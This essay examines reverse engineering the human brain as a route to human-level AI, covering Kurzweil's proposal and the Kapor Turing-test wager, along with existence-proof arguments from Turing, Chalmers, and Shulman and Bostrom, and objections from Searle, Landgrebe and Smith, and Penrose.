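# Reverse engineering the human brain as a route to strong AI: neuron models and the existence-proof argument

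## The proposal to build AI by studying the brain

Reverse engineering the brain means working out from measurements how its circuits operate, well enough to build something that does the same job. The idea of reaching artificial intelligence this way goes back at least to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified nerve cells mathematically. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who spent decades working on pattern recognition, including speech recognition. He devoted the fourth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to the idea. He argues that human-level machine intelligence is feasible because the brain already produces intelligence from ordinary matter, and because engineers can model the brain's parts mathematically and run those models on computers.

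Kurzweil calls the goal strong AI, which he defines as artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. He expects any machine that reaches the human level to surpass it almost at once, so in practice the term covers a machine at or above the human level in every area. The philosopher John Searle had introduced the term in 1980 for a thesis he rejected, that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. A machine that outperformed people at every intellectual task but understood nothing would be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, yet it would not support the thesis Searle rejected. If a program really had the mind of a mouse, it would confirm that thesis but fall far short of Kurzweil's goal. Kurzweil's sense is the relevant one here because his proposal concerns what a machine can do.

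### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. A neuron receives signals mostly on a tree of short branches, the dendrites, and sends its own along a single fibre, the axon. It keeps different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside, which produces a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside is negative by about 70 thousandths of a volt. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within one or two thousandths of a second. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon.

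One spike from a neuron looks much like the next, so most of the information lies in when spikes occur and how often. The physiologist E. D. Adrian found that a stronger stimulus makes a sensory nerve fire more often. In an experiment in the 1920s, he connected electrodes on a toad's optic nerve to a loudspeaker in a nearly dark room. The speaker kept crackling, which he could not explain until he noticed that the noise followed his own movements in front of the toad's eye.

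A synapse is the junction where a branch of the axon meets another neuron. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases molecules that cross a tiny gap and raise or lower the next cell's membrane voltage. Modellers represent the size and direction of this change as a number called the synaptic weight, which is positive if the synapse excites the next cell and negative if it inhibits it. If a neuron needs a total input of 1 to fire, and spikes arrive together through synapses with weights 0.7, 0.6 and −0.5, the sum is 0.8 and the neuron does not fire. Without the inhibiting input, the sum would be 1.3 and it would fire. Much of learning consists of changes in these weights, along with the growth and loss of whole synapses.

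Kurzweil uses round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Later counts put the neurons nearer 86 billion, and estimates of the synapses range from his figure to several times more. He estimates that each neuron performs roughly 200 operations a second, which is slow by electronic standards. Yet people recognise an object in about 150 milliseconds, which leaves time for perhaps thirty such operations in a row, so the brain must get its power from doing an enormous number of things at once.

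### Scanning, modelling and improving

Kurzweil thought that AI research up to 2005 had mostly developed without drawing on the brain, because researchers lacked instruments that could show how the brain does things. He argued that a computer with the brain's capacity would still need the brain's organisation, or something equally good, which he called the software of intelligence. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (*Partisan Review*, 2002), he compared the search for this software to the Human Genome Project. Biologists had most of the genome's raw data by then but still had to understand it, and he said brain research was at an even earlier stage.

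The work begins with scanning, but the noninvasive scanners of 2005 were far too coarse. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, resolved one to three millimetres and typically lagged by seconds. Magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons, was accurate to the millisecond but could locate activity only to within about a centimetre. A cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, holds tens of thousands of neurons. Kurzweil compares using such scanners to studying an unknown computer by holding magnetic sensors to its case. The sensors would reveal which circuit board is busy during a database update, but very little about how the update works. An engineer copying a competitor's circuit clips probes onto it. For the brain, Kurzweil expected the probes to be nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would travel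 through the capillaries in their billions and record neurons from close by. He predicted they would arrive in the 2020s, but nobody has built them.

His confidence came largely from trends. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a catalogue of the book's forecasts, reports that scanning tools were doubling their resolution every year and that databases of brain scans and models were growing at about the same rate.

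The next step is to model the brain one region at a time. Kurzweil treats the brain as several hundred regions, each with its own cell types, wiring and methods, and argues that a model of a region can be simpler than a model of a single cell in it. He compares this to the pancreas, where the chemistry of one islet cell is enormously complicated but describing how millions of them together regulate insulin is much easier. The argument seems most persuasive where the cells of a region do much the same thing and their effects add up. It is weaker where individual synapses each store different information. Kurzweil partly concedes this, noting that simulations of regions that hold skills and memories in particular connections do use detailed cell models, but he adds that even these need far less computing than the number of parts would suggest. He cites working models of parts of the hearing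 system, the cerebellum and the hippocampus as evidence that the method works.

Once modellers know what a brain region computes, they can write it down as an algorithm, change it and run it on electronics, which act in billionths of a second rather than the thousandths that neurons take. Machines can also copy what they have learned. One of Kurzweil's companies spent years training a single research computer to recognise continuous speech, and any other computer could then load the result in seconds. A person who has learned French cannot transfer it directly to a friend. Kurzweil expected engineers to combine the brain's methods with these advantages and with whatever else AI research had produced.

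### Copying a brain, extracting its principles, borrowing from it

People who talk about building AI from the brain may have any of three aims, which require very different amounts of information. A circuit that detects motion illustrates these differences.

In this model, two light receptors, A and B, sit side by side. The circuit delays A's signal by a fixed time, then compares it with B's and responds strongly if the two arrive together. A spot of light moving from A towards B reaches A first, so the signals coincide if the crossing takes as long as the delay. A spot moving the other way reaches B first, so the delay pushes the signals further apart and the response is weak. If the receptors receive light from points a distance *d* apart and the delay is *τ*, the circuit responds best to a speed of *d*/*τ*. With points 2 degrees apart and a delay of 40 milliseconds, that is 50 degrees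 a second. A faster spot reaches B before A's delayed signal arrives, so the response falls as speed increases beyond this point. Kurzweil reports that experiments on animals, and on what people say they see, closely matched the model, including this odd prediction.

Copying this circuit as it exists in one particular fly requires reproducing every neuron involved, every synapse and its weight, and the actual delay at each pair of receptors. If the fly has a damaged patch in its left eye, the copy has to miss motion there too. Doing the same for a whole brain is called brain emulation, which means building a computer model meant to match a particular brain's components and internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Kurzweil calls it uploading when the purpose is to carry over a person's memories and personality.

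Extracting the operating principle requires much less information. The researcher needs the delay-and-compare rule, a typical value for the delay, and evidence that real circuits follow the rule. The drop in response at high speed helps to provide that evidence. The measurements can come from many different flies. An engineer who knows the rule can also improve on the animal, for instance by adding a second pair of receptors with a shorter delay to detect faster motion.

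Loose inspiration borrows only the idea of comparing neighbouring points over time. A programmer might compare successive frames of video, or train a network on film clips, without checking whether anything inside resembles an eye. Today's artificial neural networks are mostly of this loosely inspired kind. They keep the weighted sum from the early neuron models, but they learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the network's errors to adjust its weights. Kurzweil himself wrote that this is not a feasible account of how living synapses change, because the backward connections it would require do not appear to exist in mammalian brains.

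In his chapter, he mainly argues for extracting principles, which he says is easier than uploading because it only requires scanning a region's connections until their basic pattern is clear. He estimates that matching human abilities would take 10¹⁶ operations per second (he writes "calculations per second") and 10¹³ bits of memory. He estimates that an upload would take 10¹⁹ operations per second and 10¹⁸ bits, a thousand times the computing and a hundred thousand times the memory. He expected machines to reach the human level by 2029 and uploading to succeed by the end of the 2030s.

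He also thought that people would have to understand the brain before they could emulate it. In theory one could copy a brain without knowing how it works, but in practice nobody would know which details to record. For example, they wouldn't know whether the overall level of some molecule in a synapse matters, or its position, or its shape. This contradicts the common view of emulation as a brute-force method that doesn't require understanding the brain.

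### The forecasts and the wager with Kapor

The 2029 date predates the 2005 book. In 1999, the year of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test within thirty years, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google*. In the *Partisan Review* piece, he described a detailed model of the human brain within twenty-five years, by 2027, as a conservative scenario. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) focused on the neocortex, the larger and evolutionarily newer part of the cortex, which it described as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps 2029 as the year of human-level AI, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. Mediafax also reports that he currently forecasts nanobots in the brain in the 2030s.

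The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in a 1950 paper. Judges hold typed conversations with people and with a computer, and the computer passes if they cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing did not specify how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be. In 2002 Kurzweil made a public bet on the test with Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, and the two had to settle these details. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the winnings go to charity. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the sum as $20,000.

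*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out demanding rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029.

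Kapor (2002) argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* that computers have no bodies, senses or feelings, and that most of what people know about living with these things is tacit, so no machine could learn it from scanned books. A machine educated that way, he argued, would be an "idiot savant" that a judge would easily spot. He also objected to the brain-based route itself. Kurzweil, he wrote, was assuming that algorithms running on networks are enough to characterise human mental activity, when hardly anything was known about, for instance, how closely the brain interacts with the hormones that regulate emotion. Kurzweil's 2005 book argues that hormones add little information to a model because what matters is their overall level, not where each molecule sits. This answers the worry about complexity, but not Kapor's more general point that the sufficiency of information processing is an assumption.

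The argument about books has fared worse. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then pick the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, a language model trained mainly on text, 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes the study, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, as the first to find machines judged human as often as actual people in Turing's set-up. A judge with two hours for each partner would have far more time for the probing questions Kapor had in mind than one with five minutes for both. Still, he expected such a machine to be easy to spot, and in short conversations it was not. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, answering a question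 posed by Barnett (2020) in *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*, have put the chance that Kurzweil's side wins at 85%.

The wager is a poor test of the brain-based route because its rules allow any nonbiological hardware and software, whether or not the design draws on neuroscience. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the machine that passed to be a functional simulation of human intelligence, and he thought its success would confirm that its builders had understood how the brain operates. But a language model that passed would win him the bet without confirming that its builders understood the brain.

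## The existence-proof argument, step by step

In 1948, two years before he proposed his test, Alan Turing wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He suggested that one way to make a thinking machine would be to take a whole man and replace his parts with machinery, including cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and some sort of electronic brain. He called this probably the "sure" way of doing it, but also "altogether too slow and impracticable". He thought the machine would be immense, would endanger the public as it roamed the countryside to learn things for itself, and would still have no contact with food, sex or sport.

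Turing was encouraged that engineers could already imitate any small part of a person, as a microphone imitates the ear. He thought they could also make fairly accurate electrical models of nerves, but he saw little point in doing so and compared it to building cars that walked on legs. He proposed starting with a brain that had almost no body and setting it to work on games, languages, code-breaking and mathematics. So he used human beings as evidence that a thinking machine was possible, then looked for an easier way to build one.

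An existence proof is a case that shows something is possible without showing how to build it. In a remark that Kurzweil quotes at the start of his fourth chapter, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg calls the brain "an existence proof that a certain arrangement of matter can produce mind", and concludes that engineers can learn by borrowing ideas from it. But he also calls it a messy product of evolution, in which many interactions exist only because of historical accidents. He suspects that the most valuable thing to learn from it might be how to make complex systems that organise themselves and withstand damage.

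Kurzweil makes the argument in his ninth chapter, where he replies to critics. Some critics argued that computers can never match people because mathematicians have proved that no computer can solve certain problems. Kurzweil answers that people can't reliably solve those problems either. In the same reply, he reasons as follows. The brain does the thinking, with some influence from the body. Brain and body consist of matter and energy, which follow natural laws. Mathematics can describe those laws, and algorithms can simulate the mathematics to any degree of precision. Therefore algorithms exist that can simulate human thought. He gives this as the basis for one version of the Church–Turing thesis, a claim about the limits of computation that he describes as a conjecture. He adds that engineers have already simulated neurons, "so why not a system of a hundred billion neurons?"

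Like Turing, Kurzweil reasons here from the parts to the whole. This seems fair as a claim about what a large enough computer could do, because a program that can simulate one neuron can simulate many, given enough computing power. But the simulation also needs the right connections among the hundred billion neurons, and no one can work those out from a good model of one neuron.

### Five premises and four conclusions

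Kurzweil's chain ends with algorithms that exist. His project also needs people to find them and to have machines that can run them, which he argues for separately. The whole argument has five premises:

1. Human brains are intelligent.
2. They work by physical mechanisms.
3. Mathematics can describe those mechanisms at some level of detail that preserves the intelligence.
4. People can build computers that run the resulting models.
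5. People can obtain the data and the insight they need to write the models.

Premises 1 and 2 alone imply that intelligence is possible in matter. This is the weakest conclusion and the hardest to deny. Premise 1 is true by definition if the human level is the standard. Centuries of medical evidence support premise 2, since strokes, anaesthetics and alcohol all change how people think by physically changing the brain. But the conclusion leaves open which kinds of matter can support intelligence. Searle, for example, has written that the brain is a biological machine, and that the way forward is to find out how it causes consciousness and then build an artificial machine that does so equally well. He denies that running a program would be enough. He is concerned with minds rather than performance, but someone could take the same position about performance and expect that an intelligent machine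 would have to contain living cells.

Adding premises 3 and 4 gives the conclusion that intelligence is possible in a computer. Both premises must be true of the same model, which is harder than satisfying each separately. A simulation of every atom in a brain would presumably preserve its intelligence, but a brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Even at one operation per atom per step, simulating a second of brain activity would take 10⁴¹ operations, compared with Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁹ for an upload. A network of simple weighted sums takes far less computation but may leave out something that matters. The argument needs a model that is detailed enough to preserve intelligence and simple enough to run. Kurzweil says that his forecasts assume nonbiological materials can reproduce the depth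 of human thinking.

The argument needs premise 5 to show that people can build such a machine. Premises 1 to 4 would all be true for a civilisation with unlimited computing power but no way to see inside a skull, yet it would be unable to copy a brain. Data alone might not be enough either, if Kurzweil is right that copying a brain requires understanding it first.

Predicting a date requires further premises, because none of the five mentions time. Kurzweil gets to 2029 by extrapolating trends in the price of computing and the resolution of scanners. Those trends could fail even if all five premises are true. If the nanobots he expected in the 2020s arrive in the 2080s, his scanning timetable will have been off by sixty years, but the delay won't show that reverse engineering the brain is impossible.

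### Proving that something exists and producing it

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a thing exists without producing it. For example, a theorem of Pierre de Fermat implies that if an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime and must have smaller factors, but the calculation does not identify them. A constructive proof would produce the factors by showing that 91 is 7 × 13. The difference matters more for large numbers. A laptop can carry out Fermat's test on a six-hundred-digit number in a fraction of a second, but there are numbers of that size that nobody can factor with any existing computer.

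The brain serves as a constructive proof that a physical system can be intelligent, because it is an example of one. It doesn't by itself prove that a program can be intelligent, because a brain is a collection of cells, not a list of instructions that someone could read out and run elsewhere. That conclusion also requires premise 3, that a mathematical description of the cells would keep whatever makes the brain intelligent. If premise 3 is true, a suitable program exists, just as a large number has factors before anyone finds them, but finding the program is a separate problem.

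Having an example of a brain is also not the same as knowing how to make one. Parents produce new human intelligences without knowing how a neuron works. Still, the brain is much more helpful to engineers than Fermat's test is to someone looking for factors, because people can open a brain and examine it, while the test gives no hint about where to look. Kurzweil emphasizes this, writing that a skull protects the brain but the right tools can reveal what is inside.

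### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the argument in a compact form. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and his emulations only have to be detailed enough to reproduce the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. He then argues:

- The human brain is a machine.
- We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
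- If we emulate it, there will be AI.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is something that prevents people from using a capacity they have, such as nuclear war, lack of interest or a ban on the research. If the job turned out to be beyond human ability, that would not count as a defeater, because people would never have had the capacity.

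Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine because every organ of the body appears to be one, in the sense that its parts and their interactions follow laws. One possible objection is that a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he finds little evidence for this kind of intervention. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

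Most of the difficulty lies in the claim that people will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers gives two reasons for it. First, computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and simulating a machine's microphysics is a way of emulating the machine. Second, science keeps improving both its understanding of biological machines and its ability to simulate them, with no limit in sight. The first reason supports only a possibility in principle, because nobody could run an atom-by-atom simulation of a brain. Whether people will be able to emulate the brain within centuries depends on whether a much coarser model would do and whether they can collect the data for it. Chalmers's single premise therefore combines most of the content of premises 3, 4 and 5, and anyone who doubts one of those has reason to doubt his.

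His remaining premise, that an emulation would be an AI, is true almost by definition, because he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. He can therefore set aside Searle's objection, since an emulation that produced superb scientific papers would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

Chalmers has a different answer for critics who think that the brain does something no computer can do. One such critic, the physicist Roger Penrose, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer. If the brain uses such processes, engineers could try to build devices that use them too. The argument would still show that people can build an artificial intelligence, but no longer that a program could be one. That would be a serious loss for Kurzweil, whose plan relies on the speed of computers and the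 ease of copying software.

Brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, but they are not evidence that anything smarter is, and Kurzweil expects strong AI to be smarter. Chalmers therefore asks whether a method of making intelligence is extendible, meaning that it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. He notes that ordinary reproduction isn't, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point greater accuracy only makes an emulation more like the person it copies. He expects emulations to help in less direct ways. They might run on faster hardware or work together in large groups, and researchers might modify them or study them to learn how thinking works in general. These suggestions are plausible, but the existence of brains doesn't prove them.

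The argument gives little indication of when human-level AI will arrive. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat more than a half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He gave little weight to hardware trends because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Kurzweil, who accepts much the same premises about the brain, expected human-level AI by 2029.

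### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument concerns the process that made the brain:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without foresight or any intelligence of its own. Chalmers thinks people, who have both, should in principle be able to do it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in 1976, comparing intelligent animals to the birds, bats and insects that showed flight was possible.

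An opponent might say that evolution needed supernatural help or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The opponent then has to deny that evolution produced intelligence in this way, but Chalmers finds it plausible that it did. Still, the existence of human beings doesn't seem enough on its own to rule out the luck.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. In both scenarios, every civilisation that studies its own history finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have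 no observers. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Because of it, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't by itself show that intelligence evolves easily.

The objection applies to both ways of using evolution as evidence. Some people infer from evolution's success that designing intelligence is not extremely hard, and that engineers will therefore probably manage it somehow. Others expect engineers to rerun evolution on computers by varying programs and selecting the best. Both groups must assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence.

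Rerunning evolution also takes a vast amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive in the world's animals at any one time, mostly in insects. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each model neuron is. (Their inputs seem to give a lower end nearer 10³⁴, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies, such as selection for better immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. They doubted that this version of the argument would succeed.

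### How much luck did evolution need?

The damage the selection effect does to the evolutionary argument depends partly on how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1000. Someone wakes up in one of these rooms, knowing the set-up, and then learns that the room is among the first ten. The dispute is over how likely that person should now think it is that the coin landed heads.

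Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Before learning the room number, the person should think heads and tails equally likely. Everyone would see a low number after heads, but only one person in a hundred would after tails, so on seeing a low number the person should put the chance of heads at 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, existing at all is also evidence that there are many observers. Someone who accepts both assumptions should start out thinking tails a hundred times likelier than heads, and after seeing the low number should think them equally likely.

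The self-indication assumption removes the objection when applied to evolution. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as there are if it is hard, so people should multiply the odds in favour of easy evolution by that amount. This would outweigh contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence, and that seems a good reason not to rest the case for AI on this assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, people can't use the fact that intelligence evolved here to infer how hard it was, so they have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

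The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from humans. Crows and elephants, which branched off from the human line later, also evolved impressive intelligence independently. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence arose in the observers' own ancestors, so these other cases are evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extremely hard. But nervous systems and human-level intelligence each evolved only once. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution could never have extended to the human level.

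The timing of human evolution gives some evidence about the rest. If it required *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which might stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, making 5.6 billion in total. So among planets like Earth where intelligence eventually evolves, the fraction where it appears as early as it did here is about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. With seven hard steps this is 21%, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With twenty it is about 1%, and with a hundred it is less than one in a billion. If this model is right, human evolution may have depended on a few extremely unlikely steps, but not on hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that probably at most one hard step occurred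 in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

They conclude that the selection effect does not cripple the evolutionary argument, although the evidence is consistent with intelligence being very hard to evolve. Even a single hard step could be so improbable that it happens on almost no planet.

### Why copying a brain needs less luck

The emulation argument largely escapes this objection. One working brain is enough to show that intelligence is possible in matter, even if it took 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets to produce it. Copying the brain also doesn't require repeating the search that led to it. If a thief opens a combination lock with a very lucky guess, anyone who sees the numbers on the dials can open it again in seconds. Copying a brain would be far more work than reading dials, but the work consists of measuring and modelling something that already exists.

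Luck could still be a problem indirectly, because if workable designs are extremely rare, small departures from the brain's design might ruin it, and a copy would have to be very accurate. Sandberg's remark that brains must tolerate fairly large variations, since people survive with them, is a partial answer. People's brains differ in size and wiring, and many people recover well from small injuries. But a modeller's simplifications may be unlike any variation that occurs in nature. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the earliest neurons might themselves have been extraordinarily hard to design. They say that models of single neurons predict their behaviour impressively well but might still have subtle flaws that matter. In that case, someone could copy all the brain's wiring correctly and still leave out something essential in the cells.

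Engineers who extract the brain's operating principles also benefit from evolution's search, if they identify those principles correctly. Those who take only loose inspiration from the brain benefit less, because they must find most of the design themselves. The brain's existence shows that at least one design works, but not that there are others they could find more easily.

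## Whether a brain can be computed at all

Kurzweil's argument depends on the inference that because the brain obeys physical laws, a computer can do what it does. Some critics accept that the brain is entirely physical but still reject the conclusion.

### The Church–Turing thesis and Deutsch's principle

In 1936 Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of rules. The logician Alonzo Church had independently reached an equivalent definition of computation. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure, given unlimited paper and time. Nobody can strictly prove it, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but nearly all mathematicians accept it.

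The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can compute by following rules. Turing proved, for instance, that no Turing machine can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether it will eventually stop. If the thesis is true, no person following rules can do this either. The thesis doesn't cover physical processes such as the firing of a neuron, so it leaves open whether some physical object could do things that no Turing machine can.

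In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. "Universal" means that one machine can simulate all of these systems with the right programs, and "operating by finite means" means that each step involves only a limited part of the machine. If a brain is a finitely realisable physical system, the principle implies that a computer can simulate it. Kurzweil needs something like this principle because the original thesis does not cover physical objects.

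Deutsch showed that Turing machines can't meet his strict standard for simulating quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. An ordinary computer can still approximate a quantum system as closely as anyone likes, but it may need an impractical amount of memory. For 300 particles with two states each, it may have to store 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

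### Landgrebe and Smith's case

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in a 2022 book that machines will never have general intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they defend this claim against the argument from Deutsch's principle. They object that a computer can only run an algorithm, an algorithm has to implement a mathematical model, and nobody can construct an adequate model of a human being. They are materialists about the mind, and they don't claim that computers are too slow.

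They distinguish systems that explicit equations can capture from what they call complex systems. The parts of a complex system depend on one another, and the system exchanges energy with its surroundings and never settles into equilibrium. Its behaviour varies with context, and the range of states open to it changes over time. They regard a person in a natural and social environment as such a system. In a conversation, for example, every remark changes the context for the next, and the speakers' intentions shift as they talk.

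Their mathematical argument centers on ergodic processes, in which the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. For example, one person who rolls a die six thousand times and six thousand people who roll once each will both average about 3.5.

To show how this can fail, Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The mean of the two multipliers is 1.05, so the expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with $100 and plays a hundred rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,000, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has about 52 cents. Only about one player in seven finishes ahead, and a few enormous winnings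 pull up the average.

The group's average is a very poor guide to a typical player's prospects. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a related problem. A learning system fits past examples, and its success on them predicts future success only if new cases come from the same distribution. They argue that human behaviour and its environment keep producing cases that no sample represents, so good results in training don't guarantee good results on new cases.

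However, the gamble itself is easy to compute. Peters supplies the rules, so a few lines of code can simulate it, including the players who are ruined. A non-ergodic process can therefore be computable. Landgrebe and Smith don't claim otherwise. They argue that nobody can supply the rules for a brain, and they warn that an example as simple as the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems.

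They give three answers to the argument from Deutsch's principle. First, the principle is a conjecture, and they think modern physics doesn't support it, because physical models mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. Second, even if the principle is true, simulating a brain requires the equations that govern that particular brain and its exact starting state, which means measuring about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment around them. Third, a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system, which would not help anyone predict an open environment.

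Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that a neural network with one layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, given enough units. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, it seems that some network must be able to approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find this network, that real situations don't stay within a fixed range, and that there might be no stable function to approximate.

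### Predicting a brain and behaving like one

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their view allows for simulating a brain in principle. They mainly dispute whether people can ever obtain the necessary models and data. They are surely right that nobody will measure every particle in a brain, but people who want to model one hope that a much coarser description, in terms of voltages and synapses, will preserve what matters.

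The difficulty of computing a brain also depends on what the model is for. Predicting exactly what one person will say next Tuesday is much harder than producing something that talks as sensibly as a person. Turing made this distinction in his 1950 paper, in reply to the objection that the nervous system works with continuous quantities. He compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that also used continuous quantities, and imagined asking one for the value of π. A digital computer couldn't predict which slightly inaccurate answer the analyser would give. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it hard to tell the two machines apart.

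A simulated brain would probably drift away from the original in the same way. A tiny error in one voltage could make a neuron fire a moment early, and eventually the two would have different thoughts. But the original person would also have had different thoughts if a door had slammed that morning, and would have been no less intelligent. Similarly, weather forecasters can't predict whether it will rain in a particular town in three months, but their models still produce realistic storms.

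Landgrebe and Smith's point about forecasting is less persuasive against a simulated brain than against a system trained on past data. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Brains do this without being able to forecast their environment. A simulation that kept whatever makes this possible should cope just as well, even though it would be no better at forecasting.

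In 2024 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport made a related objection to their book, arguing that they had shown at most that a perfect model is out of reach with current mathematics, and that intelligence may not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith reply to this kind of objection that intelligence requires the whole system to function, since intoxication and neurological disease impair people by disturbing only part of it. These impairments show that some details matter. But people remain intelligent through many changes to their brains, so the impairments don't show that a model must include everything. Whether a practical model can include enough detail is an empirical question, and the non-ergodicity of human life doesn't settle it.

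### Penrose and non-computable physics

If Penrose is right that some of the brain's physics can't be reproduced by any algorithm, Deutsch's principle is false. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), begins with a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof strong enough for arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules did prove it, they would have proved something false. So if they prove only truths, the statement is true and they can't prove it. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true for any rules they trust, so their understanding can't consist of following rules.

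The usual reply is that mathematicians can see only that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove that too. Mathematicians may be confident that a short list of axioms is consistent, but if the brain runs an algorithm, it is presumably enormous, nobody has written it down, and no one could check it for contradictions. It may well contain some, because mathematicians make mistakes. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that, like a mathematician, is usually right about mathematics and sometimes wrong.

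Penrose's physics is just as controversial. As Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, but not the kind a Turing machine can do. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not support this conclusion, because computers can calculate its predictions, however slowly. Penrose therefore proposes that quantum states collapse through an undiscovered, noncomputable process involving gravity. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggests that brains use this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

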